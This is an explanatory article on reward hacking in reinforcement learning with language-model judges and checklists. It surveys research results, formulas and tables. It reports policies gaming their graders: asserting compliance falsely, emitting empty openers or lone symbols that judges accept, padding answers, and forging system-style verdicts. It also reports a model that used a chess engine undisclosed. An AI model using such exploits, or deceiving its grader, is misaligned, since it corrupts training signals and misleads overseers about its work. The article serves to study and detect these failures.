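# Reward hacking against language-model judges, and checklists built from observed exploits

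## How a language model is trained against a language-model judge

Large language models learn to follow instructions in stages. They first learn to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Most then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A short program can grade answers to a math problem with a known solution, but no such program exists for a task like rewriting a travel guide in a warmer tone and dropping the places already mentioned. For tasks like this, developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader.

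The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model that grades its responses is the *judge*. The judge usually works from a *checklist* (many researchers call it a rubric), a written list of *criteria* that a response either meets or fails. The resulting score, the reward, is only a proxy for the quality the developers want. A policy can raise its reward without answering any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers often respond by adding criteria that forbid the tricks they have seen. Whether those criteria keep working depends a good deal on how the training loop works.

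### Why a program often cannot do the grading

A script can easily check some instructions, such as a word count, a keyword or a format, but many requests also contain instructions that it can't check. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,645 prompts written by human experts, with instructions about tone, audience, structure, length, things to leave out, and things to do only under some condition. One prompt is for an invitation to a child's birthday party in the voice of a friendly dragon. A script can count the invitation's exclamation marks, but it can't check whether the dragon sounds friendly.

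Conversations make this harder, because instructions accumulate. In one example from the benchmark, the user asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, then asks for songs that differ from the earlier suggestions. The last response has to satisfy all of these requests. The benchmark's multi-turn conversations average 7.69 turns, and those with a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation) average 11.21.

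Programs also miss whatever nobody wrote a check for. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. The model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, and the checking program gave it full credit. Language-model judges rated that response 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint. Across five set-ups, training models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on such programs raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 but lowered average response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. These quality ratings also come from a language model, so they are not ground truth, but that model played no part in the reward, so the trained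 models had no chance to adapt to it.

### The judge and its checklist

"Is this a good response?" is a vague question, and two graders may well answer it differently. A checklist replaces it with several narrow ones. He and colleagues print a checklist for a guide to hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States, in a conversation where the user has already received one version of the guide. They also print a human expert's verdicts on one response:

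| | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | met |
| 2 | Puts each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header | failed |
| 3 | Follows each header with one to three short paragraphs | met |
| 4 | Orders the hikes from shortest to longest average time | met |
| 5 | Ends each section with the time the hike takes | met |
| 6 | Writes times in the form "Xhrs Xmins" | met |
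| 7 | Replaces two trails from the previous version with others | met |

The headers were bold but not italic or underlined, so the response fails criterion 2 and meets the other six. A program could check criterion 6 and most of criterion 2. Checking criterion 7 requires comparing the response with an earlier turn, and checking criterion 1 requires some knowledge of where the trails are.

During training, the judge used by He and colleagues receives the conversation so far, the user's latest message, the response and the checklist. It answers each question on the checklist and gives an overall yes or no. Experts can write checklists by hand for a benchmark, but training needs thousands of prompts, so another language model usually writes the checklists.

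### From verdicts to a reward

The training algorithm needs a single number for each response. Let $K$ be the number of criteria, and let $v_k$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it fails. Three formulas are commonly used to combine the $v_k$ into that number.

The **all-or-nothing** reward is 1 only if the response meets every criterion:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

The **fractional** reward is the share of criteria met:

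$$R_{\text{frac}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

The **weighted sum** gives each criterion a weight $w_k$ for its importance, then divides by the total weight so that prompts with different checklists stay comparable:

$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

The hiking response gets an all-or-nothing reward of 0 and a fractional reward of 6/7, or about 0.86. The weighted sum requires someone to choose weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.0 for criteria labelled Essential, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. A fourth label, Pitfall, covers errors to avoid and has a weight of 0.9. If a developer labels criteria 1 and 7 Essential, 2 and 6 Optional, and the rest Important, the weights add up to 4.7. The response loses only the 0.3 for its headers, so its reward is 4.4/4.7, or about 0.94. If the developer had labelled the header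 criterion Essential, the same response would get 4.4/5.4, or about 0.81.

There is little evidence on which formula works best. He et al. trained the same model with each of two rewards and measured how often its responses met every criterion on their benchmark. The all-or-nothing reward averaged 58.1% and the fractional reward 53.6%, but the measure is also all-or-nothing, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The fractional reward did much worse on single-turn prompts (49.8% against 66.4%) and better on multi-turn ones (64.4% against 56.4%). There were no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of this is noise. For an equal mix of the two rewards, they report an average of 55.7%, but the three category scores printed beside it average 52.8%, which would put the mix last rather than in the middle.

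### From a reward to an update

Most recent work of this kind turns rewards into learning with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ. The judge grades all of them. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each response, which is the distance of its reward $r_i$ above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

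$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage depends only on how a response compares with the others in its group, so a mediocre response among bad ones becomes more likely.

Suppose the policy writes four hiking guides, which meet 7, 6, 6 and 3 of the seven criteria, and one of the two sixes is the response in the table above. The choice of reward then changes what the policy learns from it:

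| Criteria met | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 6 | 0.86 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.86 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −1.67 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional reward makes the model somewhat more likely to write the guide with the wrong headers, but the all-or-nothing reward makes it less likely to, by exactly the same amount as for the guide that failed four criteria.

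If the judge makes one mistake and passes the headers, the guide's advantage rises from +0.33 to +0.76 under the fractional reward, and from −0.58 to +1.00 under the all-or-nothing reward. He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward may be the noisier of the two, since every wrong verdict on a criterion shifts it a little. That is plausible for responses with several failures, where one wrong verdict leaves the all-or-nothing reward at 0. But for a response with a single failure, the all-or-nothing reward is noisier, because wrongly passing that criterion raises it from 0 to its full value.

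The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all or nearly no responses succeed. With an all-or-nothing reward and a share $p$ of successes in the group, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when half the group succeeds and about 2.65 when one response in eight does. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone success, even if the judge passed it by mistake. When every response in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this often happens on hard prompts with long checklists.

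The update itself works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. It does not separate the sentence that satisfied the judge from the sentences around it, and only over many groups do the features that go along with high reward stand out. For each token, the algorithm takes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and maximises

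$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

The clipping removes any gain from moving $\rho$ more than a small $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, so no single batch of grades can change the policy much. The policy then writes new responses and the loop repeats.

Many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

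$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every response and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues. Some recipes drop the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, does so to let the policy explore more freely. The penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the responses, so it holds back a policy that is learning to satisfy the user in the same way as one that is learning to fool the judge.

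### Where the method came from

Before judges with checklists, developers mostly used learned reward models. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network learns to predict which one they prefer and outputs a single number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains hard against such a network. Human ratings cost too much for this, so they let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters play the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and policies trained against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

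$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient above). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse by the gold standard. Better proxies help: more comparison data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. The KL penalty did not help in the way one might hope. It slowed the drift, but at any given distance from the starting policy the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty amounted to stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. The question is still live: Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fit a new law that takes into account how much preference data the proxy learned from, with a gold model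 of 70 billion parameters.

A learned reward model is also opaque, since a single number does not show what the policy did well. Checklists were partly an answer to that problem. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and had small models write responses of varying quality to each. A large model then turned the ways a response could fail into yes/no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored each response on each question from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When the large model was confident that code could answer a question exactly, they also included a program's result in the average.

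Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation rather than GRPO. The starting policy wrote two responses to each prompt, the weighted checklist score determined which was better, and the policy was trained on these fixed pairs to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. This matters for gaming because in GRPO the policy keeps producing new responses and learning which ones score well, whereas here the judge scored only responses from the starting policy. Even so, in early experiments the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so they added one general criterion to every checklist to stop it. The finished method improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, including gains of 4 points on one measure of meeting every constraint and 6 points on another instruction-following test. No other source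 of automatic feedback in their comparison helped on all five, though one learned reward model beat the checklists by a wide margin on a test of general conversation.

*Rubrics as Rewards* used checklists in GRPO training in the same year, for medicine and science rather than instruction following. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, sampled 16 responses per prompt, and used the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared the weighted sum with a version in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating did best, beating a judge without a checklist by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The 7% is arguably more reliable because multiple-choice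 questions have fixed answers. GPT-4o mini also graded HealthBench, so part of the larger gain may come from answers that suit this particular judge. Using the same checklist for every prompt did worse than writing one for each prompt.

By 2026 the approach had spread widely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods, including some for agents, images and audio. Eight of the 19 train with GRPO. *MatrixReward* (2026) has a fairly typical set-up: an 8-billion-parameter policy, a larger judge from the same model family, three to five weighted criteria per prompt, groups of eight responses and 480 training steps. Judge fees can be very low. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 for 50 steps in a demonstration on single-turn AdvancedIF prompts.

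The gains do not always carry over to instructions that a program can check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained with checklist rewards, improved on several open-ended writing and chat benchmarks but scored lower on two program-checked tests of instruction following. The paper proposes keeping the judge and its checklist, adding an overall score, and using code to check the hard constraints.

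## What counts as gaming the judge

Training is supposed to raise the reward, so a rising reward curve cannot show by itself whether a policy is getting better or gaming its judge. To tell the two apart, it helps to split the judge's score into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

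$$J(x,y) = Q(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $Q$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The bias term covers whatever the judge systematically rewards although it is no part of quality, such as self-praise or a flattering tone. Noise can also produce an undeserved reward, but a lucky verdict does not repeat, so the policy learns little from it over many updates. A bias pays every time.

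Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training that increases the average bias while average quality stagnates or falls:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[Q] \le 0$$

The second condition is rather strict, since it does not count a policy that becomes slightly more accurate and much more flattering as hacking, even if flattery accounted for most of its extra reward. It seems better to count any growth in the bias term as hacking and use the change in quality to measure the harm.

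Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a different definition. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when the trained policy gets less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation requirement rules out absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that would also make a policy worse, but nobody would call it gaming a reasonable measure. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times. The trained cars block the motorway on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but leaves everyone else stuck.

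*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier and even stricter definition, calling a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Across all possible policies, a proxy meets this definition only if it rescales the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every checklist is therefore hackable in principle, and what matters is how far a given training run has gone in hacking it.

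### Judge errors and checklist omissions

The bias term mixes two different failures. Let $C$ be the score that a faultless judge would give using the same checklist. Leaving noise aside,

$$J - Q = (J - C) + (C - Q)$$

The first type is *judge error*. For example, a criterion requires at least three symptoms, and the judge marks it as met when the response lists only two. The second type is *checklist omission*. For example, a response lists three real symptoms and adds two invented statistics. The judge marks every criterion correctly, but the score is too high because no criterion covers accuracy.

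*MetaRubric* (2026) tests for judge errors by removing the evidence a criterion requires from a response and checking whether the judge still credits the criterion. It calls such credit vacuous. This test cannot find omissions, because in those cases the response has earned every credit it received.

Adding a check also works differently on each. Suppose a checklist has seven equally weighted criteria, and two responses each meet six of them. One response tricks the judge into passing it on the seventh, so it scores 7/7 against 6/7. The developer then adds an eighth item that forbids the trick. If the judge applies the new item correctly, both responses score 7/8, because the false pass still earns a point and the new item only cancels it out. If the judge misses the trick again, the response that used it still leads, 8/8 to 7/8. A better judge or a clearer seventh criterion would remove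 the false credit directly.

Now suppose both responses really meet all seven criteria, but one contains invented statistics. They tie at 7/7 until the developer adds an item against invented statistics, and then the honest response wins by 8/8 to 7/8. The new item corrects an omission in the reward. But recognising an invented statistic is harder than noticing whether a response mentions a symptom, so the invented statistics may still go unpenalised, now because of a judge error.

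### Two measures

Nobody can observe $Q$ or $B$ directly, so researchers substitute a gold judge, a stronger or independent evaluator that plays no part in the reward. The simplest measure is the *proxy–gold gap*, the average difference between the two scores over $N$ responses:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R^{\text{proxy}}_i - R^{\text{gold}}_i\right)$$

Wang and colleagues track this gap in a test environment where they add a known bias to the judge, so the gold score is the judge's score without the added bias.

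The second measure looks at single criteria. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the training judge accepts criterion $k$, and $g_k$ be 1 if the gold judge does. The *false-credit share* is the proportion of accepted criteria that the gold judge rejects:

$$F = \frac{\sum_k a_k(1-g_k)}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Suppose the gold judge passes 30 of 100 criteria. The training judge passes 25 of those 30, plus 10 that the gold judge fails, for a total of 35. The pass rates differ by only 5 points because the training judge's 5 wrong rejections offset half of its 10 wrong acceptances. The false-credit share is 10/35, or 29%.

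Papers divide the number of errors by different totals, so their figures are hard to compare. Those ten errors are 10% of all verdicts, 29% of accepted criteria and 14% of the criteria that should fail. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses the last of these measures, the usual false-positive rate.

If the gold judge grades with the same checklist, both measures capture only judge error. The gold judge has to grade without the checklist to detect anything the checklist omits.

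### A study that measured both failures

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in the same training runs, in medicine and science rather than instruction following. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own checklist. In each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the gold judge.

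Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of verdicts in both subjects. GPT-4o mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors were criteria it accepted but the panel rejected. In science it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. If every criterion weighed the same, its science scores would have been about 15 points too high before training began.

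Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This is the false-credit share for recent gains only. The last column below comes from a separate comparison in which judges rated responses from 1 to 7 without a checklist.

| Run | New credits the panel rejects | Change in overall quality |
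|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The quality figures appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone. For the strong-judge medical run, the average across the whole panel is −1.02.

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. The score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. (The paper's text gives the loss as 25% of the gain, but its printed scores work out to 19%.) Both measures end above their starting point, so they show no hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but by Wang and colleagues'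 definition hacking began around the peak. The ratings without a checklist fell well below the base model's, which counts as hacking under either definition.

Chance alone could have raised the share of rejected credits. A criterion that flips from failed to met by chance also counts as newly credited, and such flips make up more of the total once real progress slows. The strong-judge runs make this less likely to be the full explanation, since their share stayed flat even as the medical run's HealthBench score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and saw a similar rise of about 25 points, though they had the resources for only one run per configuration.

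They then sorted all 53,447 rejected credits by the mistake the judge had made. In 36.0% the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6% the judge credited something the response only implied or left out. In 29.4% it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

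The panel also makes mistakes. When compared with about 3,200 human expert verdicts per subject, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored about as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's own mistakes. GPT-4o mini was clearly worse, at 76.3 and 74.5.

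Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tried a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the checklist was removed. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write the same responses without the checklist. Within each run, this signal tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak judge's reward was still at or near its maximum when training ended, so it could not be used to detect that peak. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the checklist, about twice what the trained model reached without it.

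### When the judge is right and the checklist is not

Training with the strong judge avoided most of the judge errors, but the panel still rated the responses worse when it judged without the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the base model with the final model from the strong-judge medical run on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged the same pairs without it. The counts in the paper's appendix, which cover the 432 prompts with a clear winner both times, give 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those prompts, the panel favoured the trained model with the checklist and the base model without it.

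The ratings without the checklist show where the trained model lost:

| Rated from 1 to 7 | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the checklists reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% goes to criteria for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind of criterion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

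By those figures, the criteria about things to avoid could have little effect on the reward. The policy gained about 13.4 points out of 100 on things to include, and would have lost only about 4.4 if it had gone on to fail every criterion about things to avoid. Adding one more prohibition at ordinary weight would hardly have changed that difference.

The reversal may overstate the damage. The judges without a checklist were still told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counted errors, with five or more false claims earning the lowest score, so a longer answer can score badly even if its individual sentences are no less reliable. In the researchers' analysis, responses that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more false claims, but the proportion of false claims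 was no higher. On HealthBench, where criteria about things to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal but disputes the explanation. It argues that the criteria are mostly fine and that the problem comes from adding them up. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate, so length alone was not the cause. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, into units that a response must satisfy as a whole recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%. More than half of the loss remains unexplained, so missing criteria may well matter too. But these results mean that a "checklist omission" can lie in the formula that combines the criteria as well as in the list itself.

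### Hard cases

A judge that prefers a longer answer is not necessarily biased, since the longer answer may contain more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests length separately from content, using 50 pairs in which the longer version adds elaboration but no new facts. Several judges preferred the padded version, although they also reliably preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) similarly treats length as something that should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. On this view, a policy is hacking when it earns reward for padding, but not when it earns reward for extra content that users want.

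Developers still need human preferences to determine what users want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. Learned reward models disagreed with people least often about list formatting (about 15% of cases), so they were mostly right to reward lists. They disagreed about vagueness and jargon in more than half of cases. Penalising a feature in every case also causes errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of breaking the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Where users want different things, $Q$ is an average over them, and the developer has to decide whose preferences count.

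A response can meet every constraint and have almost no content. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives the example of a nature haiku judged on its syllable count and its number of nature words. The first line is "tree" repeated five times, and the last is "leaf" repeated five times. The poem meets both criteria, so the judge has made no error. The problem is an omission in the checklist, as with the near-empty answers that Yoon and colleagues found. If training makes such responses more common, that is reward hacking.

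If the gold judge has a bias $B_{\text{gold}}$, the gap measures $B - B_{\text{gold}}$, so any bias the two judges share cancels out. A policy could exploit a shared bias throughout training while the gap stayed at zero. This is still hacking, but it would not show up in either measure.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. The effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges is

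$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent judges would almost never have been wrong. At the same correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 votes. The task was not checklist grading, so the number may not carry over exactly. But Pombal and colleagues, who did study checklist grading, likewise found that a vote among five model families reduced judges' bias towards their own outputs without removing it. A weaker policy can also learn tricks that fool several strong judges, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

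Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as false only when all three panel members reject it, so a bias that the judge shares with even one member lowers their figures for false credit. Human graders and tests such as removing the evidence are less prone to this problem.

### Is the term well defined when the instruction is ambiguous?

All of this assumes there is a fact about what the user or developer wanted. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, questions that assumption with an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said that it was evaluating "your ability to play chess" and that only a win against a strong chess program would score. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19 of them, and never disclosed the engine. Earlier work had treated this behaviour as reward hacking. Hoang objects that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count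 them as part of its ability. The model used the engine in none of five games when a linked file defined its own ability as what it could work out for itself. Changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning" in the prompt cut engine use to one game in ten. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a stated one.

Brendan Long replies in a comment on Hoang's post that this is little comfort in practice. A researcher can try dozens of wordings and keep the one that works (Hoang tried 41), but someone relying on an AI needs to know before asking that it will do what they meant.

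Both points seem right, but they concern different things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes between a model that cheats on a task described in its prompt and a training process that reinforces behaviour the developers did not want to reward. Hoang's objection applies mainly to the first, where "cheating" suggests that the model understood the rule. The second depends on the model, the training reward and the true reward, regardless of what the model understood. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policy never saw the checklist during training.

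Ambiguous requests still cause trouble in training, because $Q$ depends on how one reads them. If a user asks for a short summary with all the key points, a two-page answer is good on one reading and poor on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that instructions in ordinary language never spell out everything they permit or forbid, so some ambiguity always remains. A cautious rule is to count reward as hacking only if no reasonable reading of the request would justify it. Reward for two symptoms counted as three clearly qualifies, but much of the disputed reward for longer answers does not. A checklist reduces the ambiguity because it commits the developer to one reading before the policy has written anything. Exploit-derived items do this less well, because developers write them after seeing the responses they want to rule out.

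## The exploits that have been observed

Researchers find exploits in two ways. In a static test, they write bad answers themselves and count how many the judge accepts. In a training run, they let a policy learn from the judge and then examine what it writes. A static test can cover many weaknesses with little effort, but it cannot show that a policy would learn to use them.

The exploits fall into four kinds. Three rely on judge errors: the judge takes a claim of correctness as evidence, accepts an answer with no content, or mistakes a tidy layout for accuracy. The fourth is literal compliance, where a response meets a constraint to the letter and does nothing else. This exploit is mostly due to omissions in the checklist. Much of the best evidence comes from mathematics and question answering, where the judge compares an answer with a reference answer instead of using a checklist.

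### Claims that the response is correct

A policy can write "this response meets all the requirements" whether or not it is true, so the sentence should not raise the response's score. Wang and colleagues call the bias toward such claims self-certification and list it alongside verbosity and flattery.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives a clear example from instruction following, in which a policy was trained with GRPO on rewards from a model called Rubric-ARM-8B. After training, 133 of the policy's 541 responses to IFEval, a test whose constraints a program can check, ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to comply. The starting model's counts were 10 and 1. But the share of IFEval prompts on which the response met every constraint fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, and accuracy on a second test, MulDimIF, fell from 51.7% to 39.3%.

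Only about one response in ten made an explicit claim, and the counts do not measure how much reward those claims earned. The claims may be part of a broader shift towards pleasing the judge. The policy also gained 9.1 points on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 after the benchmark's correction for style. A different reward model, Rubric-RM-8B, produced counts of only 17 and 1, so the habit depends on which model does the grading.

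*OPD Before RL* (2026) tries to measure how much such claims raise a response's score. Its baseline policy increasingly claimed to satisfy the checklist even when it had left out the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. The researchers found these responses by keyword and had Qwen3-32B grade them again, with new instructions that gave no credit for claims alone and required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from the quotation rule, which could make a judge stricter with honest answers too. Mahmoud and colleagues note that He et al. also found long self-evaluations in their training runs.

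The broadest static test comes from mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, wrote 13 families of fake answers and tried them on 471 problems. Eight families assert that the answer is correct, in various wordings, languages and kinds of markup. Three imitate a verdict or an instruction from the grading system. The other two, lone symbols and random characters, assert nothing. A sound judge would reject every one. The table gives the percentage that each judge accepted:

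| Judge | Claim with an empty justification | Fake system message | Lone symbol | Random characters | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.6 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 37.8 | 32.1 | 18.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.5 | 1.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
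| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 27.6 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| xVerify-3B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Larger judges generally did better, but versions specialised for mathematics did much worse than general versions of the same size. xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted almost none of the exploits. Huang and colleagues suggest that false claims can mislead a judge by influencing its written reasoning. That is plausible, but xVerify was also trained differently from the other judges, which may explain some of the difference.

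### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this weakness when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging each answer against a reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs were the same two-word heading, of the kind that normally introduces a chain of reasoning, with no reasoning or answer after it. Nearly all the rest were similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct. The run's KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

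The researchers then tested ten such answers on five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. Some answers were punctuation marks or a blank space, and others were opening phrases in four languages.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
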